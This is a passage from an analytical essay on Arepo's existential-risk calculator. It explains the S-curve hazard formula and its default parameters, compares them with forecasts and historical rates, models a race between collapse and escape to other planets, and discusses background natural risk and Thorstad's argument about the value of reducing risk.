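A modeller could instead define the stages by named technologies, such as the first engineered pandemic weapon or the first Moon base. Arepo prefers years because much of the relevant data is annual, including economic output and many estimates of risk. A forecast for a fixed date, such as the chance of extinction by 2100, is harder to use because the number of progress years before then depends on future setbacks. As a first approximation, Arepo suggests counting each calendar year as one progress year.

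The drawback is that a single number, the progress year, has to represent all of technology. A civilisation with excellent rockets and poor biology may be in the same progress year as one with the reverse, but it faces different dangers. The calculator therefore gives each exit its own horizontal scale, so a user who expects a decade of extra effort on spaceflight can compress the escape curve without changing the others.

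### The function

Arepo wanted a curve that looked like an S but had a definite starting point, and adopted a formula suggested by Nick Krempel. For a civilisation in progress year x,

hazard = B / (1 + u^(−A) e^(−u)), where u = (x − E)/C

- B is the ceiling, the highest yearly chance that the curve approaches.
- E is the starting year. Up to progress year E the hazard is zero.
- C is the horizontal scale. Doubling it makes the climb take twice as long.
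- A is the sharpness, which controls how slow the beginning is and how steep the middle.

Since u^(−A) is the same as e^(−A ln u), we can rewrite the formula as

hazard = B / (1 + e^(−(u + A ln u)))

This is the ordinary logistic function, applied to u + A ln u instead of to u. The ratio of the hazard to the room left below the ceiling shows the difference more plainly. For an ordinary logistic curve this ratio grows exponentially. Here it is

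hazard / (B − hazard) = u^A e^u

The extra factor u^A is zero when u is zero, so the hazard starts at exactly zero. An ordinary logistic curve never reaches zero, so it would give medieval Europe a tiny chance of destroying itself with nuclear weapons. When u is large, e^u grows much faster than u^A, so the curve approaches its ceiling much as a logistic curve does.

Close to the start, e^u is about 1 and the hazard is roughly B × u^A. If A is 2, a civilisation twice as far from the start has four times the hazard, which gives the slow beginning of an S-curve. If A is 1, the hazard rises in a straight line at first and then bends towards the ceiling. If A is below 1, the curve is steepest at the start. So a sharpness A of 1 or less gives a diminishing-returns curve, and the same formula covers both shapes Arepo has in mind.

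The table shows how much of its ceiling the hazard has reached at different distances from the start.

| Sharpness A | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31% | 56% | 73% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 73% | 94% |
| 2 | 1% | 29% | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.5% | 73% | 99.8% |

All the curves pass through the same point at u = 1, because ln 1 is zero and A drops out. C is therefore the number of progress years the hazard takes, from its start, to reach 73% of its ceiling. Increasing A lowers the curve before that point and raises it afterwards.

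Arepo's written formula has ambiguous brackets, so it can also be read as raising x − E to the power −A before dividing by C, instead of after. On that reading, C would no longer be the simple horizontal stretch that Arepo describes. The default chance of becoming multiplanetary would also jump to almost 7% a year within one progress year of its start, so the curve would have no slow beginning.

The calculator makes two additions to this formula. It adds a small constant to each harmful hazard, and it stretches the curves in reruns.

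### The default curves

The full calculator needs about 65 parameters, most of which only set the shapes of its curves. Arepo published an optimistic set and a pessimistic set, and made the pessimistic one the default because it was closer to Arepo's best guess. The table gives the four parameters for each exit from the current time of perils. The last column, calculated from those four, gives the progress year in which the hazard reaches half its ceiling.

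| Exit | Ceiling B | Scale C | Start E | Sharpness A | Half of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.00054 | 108 | 15 | 6 | year 108 |
| Fall to preindustrial | 0.0008 | 180 | 5 | 0.4 | year 74 |
| Fall to industrial | 0.0056 | 180 | 0 | 0.9 | year 98 |
| Multiplanetary | 0.07 | 240 | 70 | 1.5 | year 226 |

A ceiling of 0.00054 means 0.054% a year. The ceiling for a fall to industrial technology is about ten times as high because Arepo imagines a fragile world. For example, if energy becomes harder to extract as the best resources run out, one large shock might bring down modern industry. Only extinction and escape follow a true S-curve. Both kinds of collapse have a sharpness below 1, so they follow diminishing-returns curves.

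In progress year 71, u is (71 − 15)/108, or 0.519. Then u⁶ is 0.0194 and e^u is 1.68, so their product is 0.0326. The hazard of extinction is B × 0.0326/1.0326, or about 0.0017% a year. The same steps give the other hazards in the next table. All these hazards are calculated from the default parameters, not taken from the output of Arepo's program, and they leave out the added constant.

| Exit | Year 25 | Year 71 | Year 171 | Year 271 |
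|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | almost 0 | 0.0017% | 0.053% | 0.054% |
| Fall to preindustrial | 0.025% | 0.039% | 0.057% | 0.067% |
| Fall to industrial | 0.091% | 0.22% | 0.40% | 0.49% |
| Multiplanetary | 0 | 0.0019% | 2.1% | 4.5% |

In year 71, a fall to industrial technology is by far the most likely exit. Over the next hundred progress years, that hazard nearly doubles, while the hazard of extinction grows about thirtyfold and then hardly changes. The chance of becoming multiplanetary is tiny in year 71 because its curve started only one year earlier. Four years later it is 0.021%, about eleven times as high. Today's chance of escape therefore depends heavily on where Arepo places the present, but the chance is so small either way that this has little effect on the longer-term forecast.

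The curve for a fall to preindustrial technology seems to rise too fast in its early years. With a sharpness of 0.4, it reaches 11% of its ceiling one progress year after it starts. That would be about 1951, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. A sharpness above 1 would have fitted the slow growth of the early arsenals better. The error matters little for a forecast that starts today, but it could matter more in a rerun, because a civilisation would go through those early years again.

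### Are the defaults reasonable?

Arepo claims no special expertise in choosing these values, and based them on Metaculus forecasts, the history of world economic output, a database of published risk estimates compiled by Michael Aird, and the views of other experts. We can check the curves against some of the forecasts by adding up the hazards from 2024 to 2100. If technology advances by one progress year per calendar year, that period runs from progress year 71 to progress year 147.

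The cumulative hazard of extinction over that period is 2.0%, which matches the 2% chance of human extinction by 2100 that Metaculus gave in March 2024. Arepo used that forecast for an earlier estimate, so the match is probably deliberate. The match also supports the reading of the brackets given above, since the other reading would give about 4%.

The cumulative hazard for escape is 43%, which on its own would give a 35% chance of becoming multiplanetary by 2100. This is half the 70% that Metaculus gave for a sustainable human presence beyond Earth by then. Some of the gap is justified, because becoming multiplanetary is harder. It requires a settlement that can found new ones even if Earth is lost, and a sustainable base may not be able to do that.

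The two kinds of collapse have a combined cumulative hazard of 26%, which means a 23% chance of collapse by 2100. Metaculus gave a 36% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. If every collapse involved such a fall, the defaults would imply that more than half of these falls would end in collapse. That seems high, because the world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic did not come close to returning the world to early industrial technology, though none of them killed a tenth of humanity.

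Historical rates of catastrophe offer another rough comparison. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or about one event in 500 years. The default hazard of collapse in year 71 is 0.26%, which is slightly higher even though collapse is a much more extreme outcome. The higher figure could be defensible if modern weapons and supply chains have made the world more dangerous than it was for most of that period, but that is one of the model's assumptions, and the historical rate cannot confirm it.

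The forecasts of war are easier to reconcile with the defaults. Most of the dates in the Samotsvety forecasters' comments fall around 2035. A 15% chance of world war over a decade is about 1.6% a year, which would match the default hazard of collapse if one world war in six led to collapse and nothing else did. Whether one in six is reasonable depends mainly on how many of those wars would become nuclear, and how well industry and farming would survive a nuclear war.

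Estimates of the extinction hazard differ far more widely. One reader of the post that introduced the calculator put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, and the chances from asteroids, supervolcanoes and terrorism even lower. The calculator's default for year 71 is about three million times the nuclear figure, although it also covers other causes, such as engineered pandemics. Arepo replied that such precise estimates deserve little trust when there is almost no information about the events, and that the calculator is meant to let people enter their own figures and argue about those. This is a fair defence of the tool, but it adds no support for the default ceiling.

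### Arepo's doubts and some simpler choices

Arepo chose the function "somewhat arbitrarily" and called A a "somewhat nebulous" parameter. Arepo thought the general shape was intuitively obvious but expected some people to disagree, and wanted a future version to let users pick from a list of functions. Arepo also accepts that the inputs are guesses and advises against taking any single output too seriously. The argument for using guesses anyway is that people who set priorities among catastrophes already make assumptions about these chances, usually without stating them.

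Arepo thinks advanced AI fits the scheme badly. Nuclear and biological weapons threaten civilisation for as long as they exist, so a yearly chance that stays near its ceiling makes sense for them. Arepo expects the development of artificial general intelligence to lead quickly to extinction, lasting security or ordinary life with a powerful new tool. The danger would then be concentrated around one period instead of staying high. The calculator has no separate states for before and after artificial general intelligence is developed. As a stopgap, Arepo suggests raising the risk of extinction in the later part of the current time of perils.

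Arepo suggested several simpler functions, including an ordinary logistic curve cut off at a starting year. This curve is familiar and still has an explicit ceiling, but the hazard would jump from zero to a small positive value at the cut. If the curve starts at 0.7% of its ceiling, as in the earlier example with k = 0.1 and a midpoint in year 50, the jump would be negligible for extinction. For escape, with a ceiling of 7% a year, the jump would be about 0.05% a year, which is larger than the default in year 71.

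Another option was a piecewise linear function, which stays at zero until the starting year, climbs in a straight line to the ceiling, and then stays flat. It needs only three numbers, each with an obvious meaning. For the multiplanetary curve, a straight climb that starts in year 70 and reaches half the ceiling at the same time as the default would give 0.67% in year 100, twice the default of 0.33%. It would give 2.3% in year 171, compared with 2.1% for the default, and both would give 4.5% in year 271. The two differ most during the S-curve's slow beginning, where there is also the least evidence about the true shape.

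More recently, Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, dropped the curves altogether. That essay uses a roughly constant yearly risk of collapse, r, and a fixed number of years, N, needed to get through the time of perils:

chance of success = (1 − r)^N

If the time of perils lasts 155 years from 1945 and the risk of collapse is 0.3% a year, humanity had an 80% chance in 2025 of getting through the remaining 75 years without a collapse. If the perils last 360 years, the chance is 43%. Arepo agrees that this model is too simple, but thinks that the earlier work "probably went too far in the other direction". A constant 0.3% is not far from the combined harmful hazards of the default curves, which rise from 0.26% in year 71 to 0.51% in year 171. The bigger difference is that the curves give a small chance of early escape and a growing chance later, whereas the simple formula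 has humanity escape in a year the user chooses in advance.

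## When does escape come before collapse?

With constant hazards, the chance of escaping first is s/(s + r) in every year. With rising curves, that ratio changes as technology advances. Under Arepo's default curves, harm is more likely than escape each year until about progress year 101, after which escape is more likely. If we leave out setbacks, about 69% of possible futures reach the multiplanetary state before a collapse or extinction. The chance of eventually becoming interstellar is only 38% in Arepo's full calculation, partly because setbacks slow technological progress and partly because a civilisation on several planets can still fail.

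### Adding up the years

A hazard matters only if the civilisation is still in the time of perils when it comes. Let s(t) be the hazard of escape in year t, and q(t) the chance that the civilisation is still in the perils at the start of that year. Then

chance of escaping first = s(1)q(1) + s(2)q(2) + s(3)q(3) + …

and q(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard of harm and escape together up to that year. A high chance of escape in the distant future adds little to the sum if most paths have already ended by then.

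Ten-year steps are accurate enough for curves this smooth. Between progress years 71 and 81, the combined hazard rises from 0.262% to 0.360% a year, an average of 0.311%. The cumulative hazard over the decade is therefore H = 0.0311, which leaves 96.9% of paths still in the perils in year 81, when the next step begins. Harm accounts for 88% of H, so 2.7% of paths have ended in harm and 0.4% in escape.

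The table repeats these steps with the default parameters. Its figures don't come from Arepo's program, and they leave out setbacks and the small added constant.

| Progress year | Harm per year | Escape per year | Still in the perils | Escaped so far | Harmed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.26% | 0.002% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 81 | 0.29% | 0.07% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 91 | 0.32% | 0.19% | 92.8% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
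| 101 | 0.35% | 0.35% | 87.3% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| 111 | 0.38% | 0.54% | 80.5% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| 121 | 0.41% | 0.76% | 72.5% | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| 131 | 0.44% | 0.99% | 63.7% | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| 141 | 0.46% | 1.24% | 54.5% | 25.3% | 20.2% |
| 151 | 0.48% | 1.51% | 45.3% | 32.2% | 22.5% |
| 171 | 0.51% | 2.06% | 28.7% | 45.1% | 26.1% |
| 201 | 0.55% | 2.87% | 11.7% | 59.1% | 29.2% |
| Eventually | | | 0% | 69% | 31% |

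The two hazards cross in year 101, or about 2054 if technology keeps advancing by one progress year per calendar year. About 72% of the paths that end in harm do so after the crossing, because 87% of all paths are still in the perils at that point and the hazard of harm is still rising.

By 2100, which is progress year 147 on the same assumption, about 29% of paths have escaped, compared with 35% for the escape curve alone. Another 22% have ended in harm, and 49% are still in the perils.

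If technology stopped for good at its year-71 level, the chance of escaping first, s/(s + r), would be less than 1%. If every curve were already at its ceiling, it would be 91%. The 69% falls between these because half of all paths end before about year 146, when the escape curve is still well short of its ceiling.

The 31% that end in harm are made up of 25% that fall back to industrial technology, 4% that fall back to preindustrial technology and 2% that go extinct.

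### Several planets are not yet success

Arepo's full program also includes setbacks, recovery from collapse and later times of perils, and it follows each path until it ends in extinction or an interstellar civilisation. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* reports the results for three sets of inputs. Each column of the table gives the chance of eventually becoming interstellar from a different starting point.

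| Inputs | Current time of perils | After a fall to preindustrial | After a fall to industrial | After becoming multiplanetary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The pessimistic inputs are the defaults, which are closer to Arepo's best guess. Arepo meant the optimistic set to reflect the view that rebuilding after a collapse would be fairly easy, at least the first time. The third set comes from David Denkenberger, who reviewed a draft of the post and co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

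The three sets of inputs differ most on recovery. In the pessimistic run, a fall to industrial technology reduces the chance of success from 0.38 to 0.25, which is about 35% of the loss from extinction. In the optimistic run, the chance falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, or about 2% of the loss from extinction. With Denkenberger's inputs, the loss is 9% of that from extinction.

Even after escape, a civilisation in the pessimistic run has only a 57% chance of becoming interstellar. Arepo sets the risk of extinction at 12% for a civilisation with two settlements and reduces it by 45% for each additional settlement. A civilisation can also lose enough settlements to return to a time of perils. Under the defaults, every civilisation that succeeds must first become multiplanetary, so even perfect safety during the current perils could raise the overall chance of success to no more than 57%.

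We can check the simpler race against the full run by multiplying the probability of each first exit by the chance of success from there. This gives 0.69 × 0.57 for escape, 0.25 × 0.25 for falls to industrial technology and 0.04 × 0.22 for falls to preindustrial technology. The total is about 0.47, compared with the published 0.38. Setbacks probably explain most of the gap, because they return a civilisation to years when escape is less likely. If we work backwards from 0.38, only about 45% of paths would escape first once setbacks count, so 69% is best read as an upper estimate.

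### Which curve matters most?

Arepo also ran the pessimistic inputs with individual dangers removed.

| Danger removed | Chance of becoming interstellar |
|---|---|
| None | 0.384 |
| Fall to industrial technology, current perils only | 0.500 |
| Fall to preindustrial technology, current perils only | 0.399 |
| Curve for direct extinction, every time of perils | 0.393 |
| The same curve, plus direct extinction after becoming multiplanetary | 0.557 |

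Of the dangers within the perils, the fall to industrial technology matters most. Removing it raises the chance by 0.117, about three fifths of the most that safety in the current perils could add. Removing the extinction curve raises it by only 0.009.

The effect of a danger depends on how often it strikes first and how much is lost when it does. Measured against today's prospects, extinction is nearly three times as bad as a fall to industrial technology. But the yearly chance of that fall has a ceiling about ten times as high, and in the race above the fall came first about ten times as often. Its risk also rises earlier, reaching 39% of its ceiling by progress year 71, when extinction risk has reached 3% of its own. Setbacks widen the difference by keeping a civilisation in those early years for longer.

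Without the fall to industrial technology, about 93% of paths in the simpler race would escape first, up from 69%. The remaining harmful curves are so low that the escape curve overtakes them within about a decade.

The largest gain comes from the last row of the table, which removes direct extinction from both states. Nearly all of that gain is due to the multiplanetary state, because removing the extinction curve from the perils alone did so little. A civilisation that has just become multiplanetary now has an 81.5% chance of success instead of 57%. So under these inputs, the dangers that remain after escape matter far more than direct extinction before it.

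This ranking depends on how hard it is to recover from a collapse. If falls to industrial technology were as common as in the race above but each lowered the chance of success by only 0.01, as in the optimistic run, preventing all of them would add about 0.003 to that chance. Preventing a 2% chance of extinction would add about 0.014. Someone who expects recovery to be easy should therefore worry more about extinction, even if collapse is ten times as likely.

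Arepo has since become more cautious about using the model for this comparison. A reader of the 2025 essay doubted that catastrophes short of extinction could account for more lost value than extinction, and asked for explicit modelling. Arepo replied that sensible modelling would be extremely hard and that the earlier model was too simple for the question. The runs still show which assumptions the result depends on most, but they don't establish how bad a collapse would be.

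### When the harmful curves rise faster

The result also depends on which technologies come first. In another run, Arepo halved the horizontal scale of all three harmful curves in the current perils, so that they climb twice as fast. Arepo also cut the escape curve's scale by a quarter, so that it climbs a third faster, and left every ceiling the same.

The chance of becoming interstellar fell from 0.384 to 0.360. In the race without setbacks, the same changes reduced the share of paths that escape first from 69% to about 65%. Faster progress towards other planets made escape available sooner, but not by enough to make up for the greater danger along the way.

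Part of this loss comes from the way Arepo changed the curves. Each curve has a fixed starting year, so compressing it also changes its past. The combined harmful hazard in year 71 rises from 0.26% to 0.45%, as if dangerous technologies had been advancing twice as fast for decades. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* lists this among the program's limitations, since a user can change a whole curve for the current perils but cannot change only the part after a chosen year.

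Arepo meant the run as a rough picture of a great-power war without nuclear weapons, in which harmful technologies would advance faster than others. Arepo assumed the distortion would last about 30 of the 150 years of perils, and so counted only a fifth of the loss. This puts the loss from such a war at 0.0047, or 1.2% of the loss from extinction. Denkenberger's inputs also give 1.2%, while the optimistic inputs give about 0.1%. Arepo calls these estimates very naive, and the fifth is clearly a guess. If the distortion lasted twice as long, the estimated loss would double.

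### Developing protective technology first

If the order matters, governments and researchers could try to change it, an approach called differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version that would delay risky technologies, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology, while investing in research that reduces risk, such as AI safety and biosafety. In the S-curve model, a delay stretches a harmful curve or moves its start to the right. Protection, such as better vaccines or food reserves, lowers the curve's ceiling.

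Protection does more good the earlier it arrives. If new technology halved every harmful hazard from year 71 onwards, the share of paths that escape first would rise from 69% to about 83%, using the same ten-year method and still assuming no setbacks. If the same protection arrived 50 years later, the share would rise only to about 76%, because 15% of paths would already have ended in harm by then. Bringing the escape curve forward by 20 years instead would raise the share to about 75%.

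*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case for putting protection first. It argues that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, and recommends taking opportunities to develop technologies that favour protection and defence. But it also warns that defences can be dangerous, because a leading military power that expected its rivals to develop the same ones might feel pressure to strike first, while it still had the advantage. Such a defence could reduce the hazard in later decades but raise it in the years before it is ready, when almost every path is still in the time of perils.

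Defence may also fail to cover enough of the dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of a strategy in which governments regulate AI lightly and rely on defensive technology to limit the harm. It argues that defences would have to work in all the relevant domains, including against every weapon of mass destruction. It accepts that they could avoid some risks, and suggests monitoring DNA synthesis as a cheap way to reduce some biological ones. Partial success also helps in the race model. Hazards add up, so a defence against one danger removes that danger's share of the total and leaves the rest.

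Delaying the harmful technologies instead would require many governments and companies to hold back together, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* acknowledges may be hard. Protection requires less coordination, since a country can stockpile vaccines without its rivals' consent.

Defenders might also get new technology first. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), new capabilities typically start out expensive and become cheaper over time, so large groups can afford them before small ones. A government could therefore deploy an expensive defence based on new science before a small group could afford the matching weapon. The argument assumes that only small organisations use the offensive capabilities. That is plausible for some engineered pandemics, but in a war between great powers the attacker can afford new technology as early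 as the defender. Arepo's collapse curves combine both kinds of danger, so someone who accepts the argument should lower the curves' ceilings only by the part that comes from small groups.

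## What does a constant background risk add?

A constant background risk makes little difference during a time of perils that lasts a century or two. It matters more over the thousands of years that a collapsed civilisation might need to rebuild. Over millions of years, even a tiny constant risk makes survival very unlikely, so humanity can expect a very long future only if the risk keeps falling after the time of perils or reaches zero.

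### What the term stands for

The harmful S-curves in Arepo's calculator start at zero, but asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humanity long before 1945. The calculator therefore adds a small constant to each of them:

hazard = background risk + curve

The constant covers natural disasters and any other danger that does not depend on technology. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* adds it only to the harmful exits. An asteroid can end a civilisation that has no technology, but a self-sustaining settlement on Mars requires technology.

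| Exit | Background risk per year | Roughly one in | Ceiling of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.00054% | 185,000 | 0.054% |
| Fall to preindustrial | 0.0016% | 62,500 | 0.08% |
| Fall to industrial | 0.0022% | 45,000 | 0.56% |
| Multiplanetary | 0 | – | 7% |

Even the risk from natural dangers depends partly on technology. Food stocks would help people survive a volcanic winter, while air travel spreads a new disease faster. A constant background risk ignores both effects, which is reasonable only if they are small or roughly cancel out.

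### How high could the natural risk be?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can measure the extinction rate directly, and adding up the known dangers would miss the unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead used how long humans have survived to bound the rate. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a constant hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too.

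A longer record gives a tighter bound. Using the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000 a year. If the hazard varied over time, the same bounds apply to its average. These are upper limits, and the record is also compatible with a natural risk of almost zero.

Survivorship bias is an obvious worry, because a species that takes a long time to develop science will find a long record of survival when it studies its past, however dangerous that past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by adding a step that humans had to take before studying their own history, such as developing language or writing. When that step has a constant chance of happening each year, the bias is small. Even if the step is extremely improbable, the one-in-ten bound rises only from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000 a year.

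The bias is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time to take the step. Suppose extinction occurs about once in 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average. Most lineages die out before they take it. The few that do take it typically do so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short record. Our long record is therefore evidence against a high rate.

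This reasoning fails if the step always takes about 200,000 years. Every observer would then find a record at least that long, so its length would carry no information about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed duration implausible. Evidence of artwork and advanced tools goes back 164,000 years in parts of Africa, whereas modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the whole process could probably have gone faster.

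Other evidence also fits the bounds. A typical mammal species has an extinction rate of at most about 1.8 per million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in 6 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are the least certain case, because estimates of their frequency range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million years. But most great ape species show no sign of a population crash from the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, so an eruption of that size probably does not come close to causing extinction.

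The calculator's background risk of extinction, 5.4 in a million per year, is about half the 1-in-87,000 bound and nearly five times the 1-in-870,000 bound. It is therefore a cautious but not unreasonable estimate of the risk of natural extinction.

The two background risks of collapse have much weaker support. Early humans had no industry to lose, so we can't infer from their survival how often natural events would destroy it. Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues more generally that deep human history tells us little about today's risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards. This seems right for collapse, but the record still supports a bound on extinction risk, provided that modern conditions have not made natural hazards more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that modern conditions might have done so, for example because a government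 could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

### Where the term matters

Over 150 years of perils, the background risk of extinction adds up to 150 × 0.0000054, or about 0.08%. The three background terms total 0.0043% a year, compared with 0.26% for the harmful curves in progress year 71. In the race between harm and escape, paths stay in the perils for about 78 more years on average, so the background terms would end only about 0.3% of the paths.

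The background term makes up a larger share of the risk when only extinction is counted, because the extinction curve starts so slowly. The term is larger than the curve until about progress year 62, and is still a third as large in year 71. The curve probably starts too slowly, since it gives almost no human-made extinction risk in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration, the risk that year was at least 0.03%. The calculator's figure for 1962 is about sixty times lower, and nearly all of it is the natural term. An average over calm and tense years should be lower than the figure for a crisis, but probably not by that much.

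Background risk matters much more after a collapse. Arepo assumes that a civilisation reduced to preindustrial technology would need roughly 10,600 years to reindustrialise, and would face an extinction risk of 0.000012 a year in that time, ten times the tightest bound on natural extinction risk. The cumulative hazard is 10,571 × 0.000012 = 0.127, which gives a 12% chance of extinction before industry returns.

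For the first rebuilding, the program also lengthens the wait by 5% and raises the yearly risk by 2%, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.136 and a 12.7% chance of extinction. This risk accounts for the whole difference between two published results. The chance of eventually becoming interstellar is 12.7% lower after a fall to preindustrial technology (0.216) than after a fall to industrial technology (0.248).

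Over such a long wait, the chance of extinction before industry returns depends heavily on the natural rate. It would be about 1% at a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, and about 50% at 1 in 14,000. The evidence from early humans is more relevant here than to the present because they, like the survivors of a collapse, lived without industry. But survivors might be few and scattered across a damaged world, which is a reason to choose a rate above the tightest bound.

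### A risk that never goes away

Some models also keep a constant risk after the perils have ended. In Rethink Priorities' model of the time of perils, the risk falls by default to 1 in 10,000 a year and no lower. At that rate, the chance of surviving any given century is 99%, but over a million years the cumulative hazard is 100 and the chance of survival is e^(−100), or about 10⁻⁴³. The model's author has said that a much smaller floor might be more realistic.

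The table shows the chance of survival under this floor and three lower ones.

| Constant risk per year | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| 1 in 185,000 (calculator's background) | 95% | 0.5% | 10⁻²³⁵ |
| 1 in 870,000 (tightest natural bound) | 99% | 32% | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

Arepo's calculator avoids this problem by counting an interstellar civilisation as a success and modelling no danger afterwards. Its results are therefore the chances of reaching that state, not of surviving there for any particular time.

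A civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if its cumulative hazard stays finite, which rules out any constant risk. A falling risk can also fail the test if it falls too slowly. Let t be the number of centuries from now and a the starting hazard per century, and compare two falling curves:

- With a hazard of a/(1 + t), the cumulative hazard is a × ln(1 + t). This grows very slowly but without limit.
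- With a hazard of a/(1 + t)², the cumulative hazard is a × t/(1 + t). This never exceeds a.

With a starting hazard of 0.2 per century, the chances of survival are:

| Hazard per century | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (constant) | 14% | 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.2/(1 + t) | 62% | 16% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.2/(1 + t)² | 83% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

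In the middle row, extinction is certain eventually, but there is still a fair chance of a very long future. In practice, the total risk over the period one cares about matters more than whether the total over all time is finite.

Natural risk also has to fall, so even a civilisation that had eliminated human-made risk would need protection from asteroids and supervolcanoes. If human-made risk followed the last row while natural risk stayed at 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving a million years would drop from 82% to about 26%.

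### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Thorstad's argument in *High risk, low reward* starts from a model with no fall in risk at all. Each century has the same value v if humanity survives it, and each has the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

Suppose someone reduces the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more of it, but the expected future is shorter, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

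If we compare equal reductions in percentage points, pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%. These values are all higher if each century is worth more than the last, but reducing risk is still worth far less to a pessimist. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000v at a risk of 0.2% and only 4.5v at 20%. Even a 90% cut to the risk in every century is worth only 45v if the risk starts at 20% and every century has the same value.

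A time of perils changes the result. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and then fall to a lower level for good. The benefit of reducing this century's risk is now

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) × (value of the safe future)

The first part is less than one century's value. The second can be enormous, but it depends on the chance of surviving the rest of the perils, which shrinks with every extra century they last. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk during the perils is 20% per century.

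| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

So the perils must be short and the later risk very low. The floor in Rethink Priorities' model is about 1% per century, which puts it in the top row, where even short perils give a modest result. Thorstad compares long perils to facing a 20% chance of death every day for a year. Someone in that position would do better to enjoy the time left than to spend everything on surviving one more day.

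Ord also points out in *The Precipice* that a high risk in every period lowers the value of reducing it in any one period. The disagreement is about how far the risk will fall and for how long, not about the mathematics. Every safe future in the table has a constant risk. If the risk kept falling fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite, the value of the safe future would have no limit in the model, and only physical limits such as the lifetimes of stars would cap it.

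### Will the risk keep falling?

Thorstad's main complaint in *High risk, low reward* is that people who expect risk to fall seldom explain why. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how wisdom would reduce risk so much. Another argument, from economics, is that a society should spend more on safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose. Aschenbrenner showed that under some conditions this would drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the risk that pessimists fear. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer that others paid.

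Shulman expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, for several reasons beyond better defences against pathogens. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters and let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. Advanced technology could also make good policies permanent, for instance by having AI systems enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. This last reason matters most in the very long run, because protections that each generation must renew could lapse. It is also the most speculative, and the same technology could make a bad policy permanent.

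Shulman also points out that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that we will never reach such a safe state. Suppose someone gives only a 10% chance to two centuries of perils followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance to a risk of 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, which is a tenth of the 160v in the table but still not small. Shulman thinks the chance of reaching a robust state is above 50%. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, because weak arguments that risk will fall justify doubting that it will, but they don't justify putting the probability at one in a thousand.

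#### Independent settlements

Settlements on other worlds could make the risk fall steadily as their number grows. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* suggests the formula

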